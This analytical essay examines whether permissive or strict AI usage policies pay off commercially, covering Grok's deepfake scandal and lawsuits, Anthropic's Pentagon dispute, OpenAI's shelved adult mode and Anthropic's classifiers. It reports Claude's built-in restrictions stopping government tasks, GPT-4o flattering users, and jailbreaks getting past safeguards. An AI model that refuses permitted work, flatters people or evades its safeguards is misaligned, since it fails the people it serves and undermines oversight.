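A permissive company therefore needs an advantage that its rivals can't copy as easily as permissiveness. Replika's users were attached to particular companions, which made them reluctant to leave even after the company removed a feature they loved. Grok could reach users through X. A leading developer would have a better model, so if it allowed erotica, as OpenAI planned to do before shelving its adult mode, it could probably take customers from smaller apps. Permissiveness would no longer set those apps apart, and the larger developer would be winning mainly because of its model's quality.

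Convenience may be the main exception. The deepfake models on Civitai took two years to reach 15 million downloads, while Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The numbers are not directly comparable, because one download can produce many images. Still, many people who would not install an image generator will type a request into an app they already have. A large developer that permits harmful uses can therefore attract users whom free models had not reached, though in Grok's case there is little sign that these users become paying customers.

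## Business and government customers

Businesses and governments have different reasons from individual users for liking or disliking restrictions. When a company buys a chatbot for its staff, the manager who chooses it is usually not the person whose requests it refuses. An employee annoyed by refusals can't cancel the subscription as a consumer could, and can only complain to that manager, who also has to consider what might happen if the chatbot refused less.

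### What organisations gain from restrictions

A company could face a lawsuit if the chatbot on its website gives a customer dangerous advice, or if an employee uses an AI tool from work to make sexual images of a colleague. Even if nobody sues, a screenshot could embarrass the company. The company also needs the chatbot to behave predictably, because it may answer thousands of customers with nobody checking. Most employers lose nothing when a chatbot refuses to write erotica, since they didn't want anyone using it for that.

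Needless refusals cost these customers money because they waste employees' paid time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 employees who each lose five minutes a month to refusals of harmless requests. At $60 an hour, that costs $600,000 a year. A looser product that never refused harmless requests, but added a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million scandal, would have an expected cost of $200,000 a year, so the company should buy the looser product.

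But suppose a third product were as strict about harmful requests as the first and wrongly refused harmless ones a tenth as often. It would cost $60,000 a year in lost time and be a better choice than either of the others. Businesses therefore have good reason to pay for accurate restrictions, but little reason to pay for frequent refusals alone.

### Security testing and medicine

Some professionals need help that a developer has good reason to refuse most people. A security tester has to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a hospital pharmacist may need to know how much of a drug would kill a patient. Refusals can stop these professionals from doing their jobs, so they have a stronger reason than most customers to try a permissive developer.

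Anthropic responded by offering different levels of permissiveness to different customers. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the company limited its Mythos models, which are good at finding security flaws, to organisations it had vetted. Everyone else could use Fable 5, a similar model with extra guardrails. If the guardrails flagged someone as a possible threat, the service switched that person to an older model.

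Vetting lets a strict developer keep some professionals who might otherwise leave. It does less to keep freelance testers and small firms, who may not qualify or may not want to wait. These customers are more like the programmers Abliteration hopes to attract.

Business customers can also suffer when restrictions are too weak. Days after Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily shut down access to both, cutting off companies that had begun to rely on Fable 5. According to Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The event was unusual, but it gives cautious buyers a reason to avoid products whose safeguards are easy to get round.

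### Anthropic's two limits

The clearest case of a customer demanding fewer restrictions comes from defence. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US government's classified networks since June 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By early 2026, the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on 26 February.

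Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two limits on different grounds. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed any lawful use would therefore allow such surveillance.

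Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. This limit is more like a supplier's warning that its product isn't suitable for a job, and Anthropic could drop it if the technology improved.

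Anthropic's restrictions had cost it revenue before. Amodei said that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which would be more than the value of the Pentagon contract.

### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But he also said that no company could "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon later accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command".

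Someone has to decide the unclear cases, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to do so in the middle of an operation. This is why it fought so hard for permission to do things it had no interest in doing. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruling that later upheld Claude's exclusion, gives some support to this worry. It describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, and it says that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

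Amodei had said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons had not held back the military's use of Claude. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic trains Claude to decline many other things. Amodei also replied that the two prohibitions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

The Pentagon, like businesses, wanted a product that behaved predictably, but it worried that Claude wouldn't follow instructions, while businesses mostly worry that a chatbot will do something it shouldn't.

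### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, gave it six months to hand over its work and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI for classified work.

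OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, this clause lets the system control such weapons wherever no such requirement exists, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies.

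OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. That is hard to confirm because the published wording gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on testing such weapons. OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on military devices, its own filters stay in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearances oversee the work. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is probably true of a drone that must work without a data link, but less clearly true of a weapon that stays connected.

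The surveillance clause at first prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that barred deliberate tracking of Americans, including through commercially bought data, which Amodei had used as an example four days earlier. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

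The new clause prohibits only intentional surveillance, so critics could still ask what happens to data about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its protections would work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also told employees that they did not "get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were right, according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes.

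If OpenAI's account is accurate, it won the contract with limits much like Anthropic's, mainly by accepting the phrase "all lawful purposes" and enforcing its limits through technology. If its critics are right, it won by permitting more. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they can't see how the military uses the system.

Politics may also have mattered. In an internal note, Amodei suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise"; he later apologised for the note. Personality differences worsened the conflict, according to Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Another company with the same limits might have been treated less harshly.

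### The court rulings

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further when it formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March and three days later ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. It relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's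 Anthropic blacklist*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

Administration officials then disagreed in public. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic". The next day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that the company was still designated a supply-chain risk.

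Michael's statement was correct because of the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a challenge to the law's use. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant the law for hostile saboteurs. The majority held that the law's application depended on what Anthropic did and required no bad motive. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion through deception.

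If the ruling stands, a company that openly limits the use of its product risks losing more than one contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could make procurement law a tool for coercing suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association and speaks for companies that want to keep control of their terms, but Henderson had a similar concern. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. OpenAI insists on controlling its own filters, so it could end up in the same position if the Pentagon came to dislike them.

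On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's order stops it from banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

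### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost military business. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Lockheed Martin, a major weapons manufacturer, said it would look to other suppliers and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single one.

The wider damage depended on how far the ban reached. Microsoft's lawyers decided it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Amodei said the vast majority of customers were unaffected (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). But a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on military work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors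 to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the designation "would decimate Anthropic". Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) reports that the writer Scott Alexander put defence contracts at perhaps 5% of the company's business. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion in February, so 5% would be about $700 million. That seems high compared with a contract worth at most $200 million, unless the estimate includes sales to contractors and other agencies.

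Either way, the loss was small compared with Anthropic's growth. Particle News reports that annualised revenue rose by $33 billion between February and the beginning of June, to $47 billion. Weiss Ratings, in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, puts it above $65 billion in July, but cautions that these are not audited yearly figures and that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud companies in a way that makes them look larger than its rivals'. Even if the true increase were half the reported $33 billion, it would be more than 20 times Alexander's estimate of the defence business.

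Anthropic might have grown even faster without its dispute with the Pentagon, and the designation and lawsuits could have put off customers who never said so. But sales to its other customers outweighed this one very large customer's demand for fewer restrictions.

### Did consumers reward Anthropic?

Consumers reacted in the opposite way from the Pentagon. In the first week of March, Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries, overtaking ChatGPT and Gemini. Semafor reported a surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal, but gave no figure.

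These users were worth much less than the publicity might suggest. Suppose seven million people signed up that week and 5% of them, roughly the share of ChatGPT users who subscribed in 2025, paid $20 a month. They would bring in $84 million a year if none cancelled. That would replace about two-fifths of a $200 million contract but only an eighth of a $700 million defence business. People who sign up to support a company's stand may also be less likely to pay than people who need a chatbot.

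It is unclear how many of the people who came to Claude in March because of the dispute stayed. Claude was still growing quickly in the autumn, so its popularity was not just a brief effect of the protest. But Anthropic released several new models in those months, and people may have stayed because of them. The protest did no obvious lasting harm to OpenAI, since ChatGPT was still adding more users than any rival at the end of the year.

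Many of these people also probably weren't looking for a chatbot that would restrict their own use more. An ordinary user loses nothing when Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance, and may feel safer, but might still be annoyed when Claude declines a harmless question. The March surge is evidence that some consumers reward limits on what governments can do, not that they want more refusals.

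### Grok's sales to government and companies

Grok is a useful comparison because xAI was more permissive and charged federal agencies very little. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply two Grok models to any agency for $0.42 over 18 months, in a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government. By May 2026, few agencies had adopted Grok, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making progress, according to a Reuters investigation described in The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*.

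The price can hardly have discouraged anyone, so agencies that avoided Grok must have had other reasons. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, twice asked the White House budget office to suspend federal use of Grok, citing answers it considered racist, antisemitic or false. Looser restrictions may have made the offensive answers more likely, but false answers are mainly a quality problem. Officials could have been worried about either, or simply preferred another model.

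Government customers do not all want the same thing from AI developers. The Pentagon, which objected most to Anthropic's restrictions, gave Grok access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the decision.

Grok's sales to private companies are harder to measure, because SpaceX's prospectus does not separate Grok's revenue from the rest of xAI's. xAI as a whole, including the social network X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025, about 22% more than the year before, and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The Next Web notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much faster. The survey that found few paying users of Grok included workers as well as consumers, which also suggests that not many people were paying to use it for work.

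xAI's largest deal with a business customer was for computers. The Next Web interprets Anthropic's lease of xAI's data centre in Memphis as a sign that Grok did not need the capacity.

### Policy or quality?

Anthropic's growth and Grok's weak sales are not enough to show that organisations prefer strict developers, because a company that buys Claude gets its programming ability, reliability and restrictions together. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic might have grown similarly with that focus and somewhat looser rules, and stricter rules would not necessarily have helped Grok.

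The timing also doesn't suggest that the Pentagon dispute caused Anthropic's revenue growth. Annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, before most people had heard of the two limits. The models' capabilities are a more plausible explanation for such fast growth than a sudden increase in demand for restrictions.

The Pentagon's decision to replace Claude shows the effect of usage policy, apart from model quality, more clearly than any sales total. Claude was already doing important work on the Pentagon's networks, and Lin found that officials kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling the company a risk, so they evidently still thought the model was useful. For this customer, a disagreement about permitted uses outweighed the model's quality.

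Few private companies would have the same reason to switch. Most have no plans to build autonomous weapons or monitor a whole population, so Anthropic's two limits don't affect them. They are more likely to leave because Claude mistakenly refuses harmless requests, and Anthropic can fix those refusals without permitting anything the Pentagon asked for.

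## Why companies loosen restrictions and why they withdraw

Developers know which customers cancel and how long each person uses a chatbot. Outsiders mostly don't, so the companies' own decisions are a clue to whether permissiveness is profitable. But executives can misjudge a market, and much of what the public knows about their reasons comes from legal complaints, whose allegations no court has yet tested. Internal documents are better evidence of what a company expected, although whoever releases them usually picks the most damaging ones.

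### OpenAI's adult mode

In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman for an example of a decision that was good for the world but not for winning. Altman replied that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. He evidently thought sexual content would attract users. Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that OpenAI should treat adults like adults.

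OpenAI missed that date, postponed the launch again and dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios reports that investors and some of the company's teams were worried about its safety measures. Grok had alarmed the investors by producing illegal sexual images of children, and by continuing to make sexual images of adults without their consent after xAI tried to fix the problem.

OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, so it could not have repeated Grok's failures in quite the same form. The investors may have feared that the public and regulators would ignore this distinction. If so, xAI's permissiveness toward a harmful use made it commercially riskier for OpenAI to permit a lawful one.

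OpenAI's age-check system misjudged ChatGPT users' ages more than 10% of the time. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 users are adults, and that the system misjudges 10% of adults and 10% of minors. It would let 10 minors into the adult mode and shut out 90 adults. OpenAI could ask everyone for an identity document instead, but some adults would refuse to link their names to their erotica, and the company would lose some of the customers it had loosened its rules to please.

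Weak demand does not seem to have been the obstacle. Axios cites a survey in which about one in five American adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. It also quotes the futurist Tracey Follows, who thought OpenAI had chosen to sell AI agents for work and did not want the regulatory pressure that came with erotica. Follows expected smaller companies to serve the erotica market instead.

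According to A Crítica, ChatGPT's usual limits on erotica still applied in September 2026. Because the adult mode never launched, no one knows how many subscribers it would have attracted. OpenAI's retreat shows only that the company came to expect more trouble from the feature than it was worth, at least for now.

### What Meta's and OpenAI's records show

The clearest document about permissive chatbot rules is Meta's internal rulebook, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in August 2025. It allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples allowing this were mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

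The rulebook shows what Meta permitted but not what it hoped to gain. Unnamed sources told Horwitz they had heard the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complain that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. If their account is accurate, it suggests Meta saw strictness as a commercial problem.

More records emerged in January 2026 from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta. In internal messages from 2024, employees wrote that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules for AI companions than his staff had proposed, and that he had rejected parental controls for them. Safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, and said the records showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users.

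These messages are authentic, but most are employees' summaries of what Zuckerberg thought, and they contain no forecast of extra users or revenue. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had an interest in longer conversations. But in the same month it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, so it evidently decided that any benefit it expected from that access did not justify keeping it at that point.

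In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* later reported that people in the trial who had the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

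In this case, which involved flattery rather than permissiveness, a developer had evidence that a less safe product would bring people back more often. It released the product, then gave up the extra return visits when the public noticed the problem.

According to the same *New York Times* investigation, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that users were not connecting with the new, safer version of the chatbot. He described intense competition and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman announced the plan for erotica that same month, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two were connected.

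Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide to keep people talking to ChatGPT. Their son Adam killed himself at 16, after months of conversations with it. They point out that OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse such conversations and later instructed them to continue and offer support. The rule change is public, but the motive is an allegation, and OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. There is also a safety argument for the change, since a flat refusal could leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

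### xAI's search for users

xAI seems to have gone further than either company. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that Musk had repeatedly promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. As part of the same effort to make Grok more popular, xAI released sexualised companions, relaxed its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks.

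One of the documents is a waiver that xAI gave to the staff who shaped Grok's answers. Knobloch writes in *Media report* that xAI used it in spring 2025 to ask them to agree to work with obscene content, including sexual content. The waiver is good evidence that xAI planned for such material well before the scandal, but it does not show that the company wanted people to use Grok to undress strangers in images.

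xAI was behind its rivals at the time. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, Musk stayed at the company's offices in summer 2025 to help it catch up, and personally oversaw the design of a "racy" chatbot. This fits the tentative finding from the AI race experiment that players who are behind take more risks.

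Sexual content may have become central to Grok's business. Herald Business repeats a report by the technology publication The Information in which two former xAI employees said it accounted for more than half of Grok's traffic. Some people used Grok's coding model for pornography because it was cheaper than the general one. If that is right, many of these users cared about price as well as permissiveness, and a cheaper competitor could have attracted them.

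*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents indicate Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Such a small team could reflect a deliberate strategy or neglect, and the figure alone cannot show which.

xAI also had a warning. The Consumer Federation of America had complained to regulators about Grok's image tool before the scandal, when it was part of a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people. As Consumer Federation of America's *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter CFA* (2026) describes it, xAI then let Grok's account on X undress anyone on command in a public feed.

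### Fewer needless refusals

Companies also loosen restrictions by making them more accurate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of a set of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

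In January 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For someone who sends 100 ordinary requests a month, the chance of at least one refusal would fall from 32% to 5% if refusals were random. In practice, refusals fall mostly on people who work in fields such as biology, so they would notice the improvement far more than the average customer would.

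Anthropic does not seem to have achieved this by weakening its protection. It reported that the new system resisted universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question, through more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing. But Anthropic designed both the filters and the tests, and the two versions did not face identical attacks, so the comparison is less exact than it looks from the refusal rates.

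The improvement also did not prevent the complaints about Fable 5, which came five months later. Anthropic had added guardrails for cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. A developer can make each filter more accurate and still refuse more often overall if it filters more subjects. The extra refusals did not make Fable 5 secure either, since a jailbreak prompted the export controls that briefly took it off the market.

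Anthropic had good commercial reasons to reduce over-refusal. It could please customers and spend less on computing, with little legal risk. xAI loosened restrictions in a way that was much more likely to lead to legal action.

### The lawsuits over Grok

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI, which by then was called SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of breaking consumer protection laws.

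Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the state also alleges SpaceX saw a market opportunity in letting people make sexual deepfakes. Oregon's attorney general accuses SpaceX of knowingly designing a product without obviously necessary safeguards and promoting their absence as "spicy mode" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026).

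Virginia's best evidence is what xAI itself wrote. In its published instructions for Grok, xAI told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. From the start, xAI also advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. These texts show that xAI wanted Grok to be permissive and thought this would appeal to people, but not that it wanted sexual images of real people or children. A court would have to decide whether to infer that.

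Both complaints rely heavily on earlier news reports, so they add less evidence about xAI's motives than their confident language suggests. When a complaint matches a news report, the report may be its source.

In its reply, which Dupré quotes, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It said that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly to tighten" them. xAI restricted Grok's account on X within about two weeks of the surge, but Conger and colleagues found that the separate app and website still let people make sexual images after that. Virginia argues that this made X's statements about the January changes misleading.

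Virginia also alleges in its complaint that temporarily limiting image generation to paying users did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". The Nation (2026) made the same criticism in January, when access came with an $8 monthly subscription.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, but the total depends on what counts as one. The penalty would be $25,000 if a court counted ten misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million Virginians who used X and were misled. Virginia also wants the companies to give up any "ill-gotten gains", and Oregon makes a similar request. A court order to hand over every dollar earned from the images would remove the profit from permitting them, but only if someone could calculate the amount.

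These are claims about deception, so they may not apply to a developer that openly advertises a product without safeguards. Such a developer could still face criminal charges or lawsuits from the people in the images.

### Private suits

People who say Grok harmed them sued long before Oregon and Virginia did. A class action from 23 January alleged that xAI knew the danger to women and girls but chose to "capitalize" on demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued over images people had traded on Discord and Telegram for other child abuse material. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) quotes their claim that xAI and Musk "saw a business opportunity".

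Michigan Public (2026) reports that a woman in Wyoming alleges her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit files. She and other plaintiffs want money and better safeguards. The City of Baltimore also sued in March, and its complaint asks for civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits and a court order to stop the alleged conduct (City of Baltimore, 2026).

xAI's main defence is that its users made the images. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, identifies this as the central legal question. If courts decide that only the person who types the request is responsible, permissiveness will be much cheaper for every developer. xAI acted on this view in July by suing a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok.

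The defence would not answer every claim. A woman in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child, and users do not choose the training data. xAI must also report suspected child exploitation, but Dupré notes that the American organisation that collects these reports found that more than 90% of the ones from xAI were useless because they lacked key information.

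The private lawsuits may take years. In July, xAI asked a federal court in San José to halt a proposed class action while it tried to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Delay makes permissiveness more attractive, since a company can collect subscription fees immediately and may not pay damages until much later.

### Regulators, fines and bans

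Governments acted faster when they could do so without a trial. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to describe its response (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Another 35 attorneys general, including those of Republican-led states such as Utah and Wyoming, signed a joint letter. They asked xAI to remove the images, take action against the people who made them and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

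The threats to fine X were larger but slower. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X had dealt properly with the risks of adding Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can fine X up to 6% of the company's yearly worldwide revenue.

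The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December 2026. Vergnolle warns that the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less, and that a weak outcome in this case would cast doubt on whether the law can deal with more contested risks, such as disinformation. Her study found that X's three annual risk reports had not assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

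The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but not for Grok's images. The reasons included misleading blue checkmarks and a poor public record of adverts (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine is therefore evidence that the Commission will penalise X, but not of what the images cost the company.

### App stores, payment firms, advertisers and investors

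Apple could have cut off one of Grok's main routes to customers in a day. It privately threatened to do so, but Grok stayed in the App Store and was still getting millions of downloads a month in April. The threat may have contributed to xAI's decision to add restrictions in January, but regulators and governments were pressing the company at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much. Apple and Google also take a share of many subscriptions sold through apps, which gives them a small financial reason to keep popular apps.

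Payment companies have been harsher toward Civitai, a website for sharing image models, than toward X, a larger business. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because of its explicit content, and Civitai banned models of real people the same month. OnlyFans had faced similar pressure from banks in 2021. In January 2026, however, X could evidently still take payments for subscriptions that let users make sexual images of real people.

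According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the state's attorney general had already demanded in 2025 that banks and payment platforms stop people profiting from sexual deepfakes. A payment firm loses little revenue by dropping a small website, but X brings in far more business, and its owner has powerful friends and a history of suing companies that withdraw from the platform. Gatekeepers such as payment firms may therefore be least likely to restrain the developers that can do the most harm.

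Grok is a poor test of whether advertisers restrain developers, because SpaceX blames the fall in its advertising revenue on technical problems. Even if the images caused some of the loss, many of X's most cautious advertisers had probably already left over earlier disputes, so a developer that still had such advertisers would have more to lose.

**Investors** seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision to drop erotica, but they did not stop SpaceX from buying xAI in February, a few weeks after the scandal, or from selling shares to the public later in the year. This may be because OpenAI needed outside money while Musk controlled both companies in the SpaceX deal, or because investors in a rocket company cared little about Grok.

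### Comparing the costs with the gains

The table compares rough numbers for xAI. It uses SpaceX's figures for the first quarter of 2026 and applies the maximum European and British percentages to the $3.2 billion that xAI and X earned in 2025.

| Item | Amount | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue above the earlier trend | about $31 million | The paywall or better models may explain it |
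| Increase in legal expenses | $33 million | SpaceX does not say how much concerned the images |
| Fall in advertising revenue | $100 million | SpaceX blames technical problems |
| Largest possible EU fine | $192 million | The Commission may impose less, or nothing |
| Largest possible British fine | $320 million | Ofcom may impose less, or nothing |

The rise in legal expenses alone was about as large as the subscription revenue that permissiveness might have added. If that extra revenue lasted a full year, it would total $124 million, less than the largest EU fine.

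However, a company would compare its gain with the expected fine, not the largest possible fine. If permissiveness earned xAI $124 million and the only cost were a $192 million fine, permissiveness would be profitable as long as the chance of the fine was below about 65%. If the gain lasted only one quarter, which fits the fall in downloads better, the chance would have to be below 16%. These calculations leave out the cost of computing, the private suits and the claims by Oregon, Virginia and Baltimore, all of which make permissiveness look less profitable.

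The possible fines have also grown since the scandal. SpaceX's AI division took in about $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, largely by leasing computers. Fines based on that figure could reach about $650 million in the EU and $1.1 billion in Britain. Regulators may not use that figure, because the law concerns the company that provides the service, and SpaceX has several subsidiaries.

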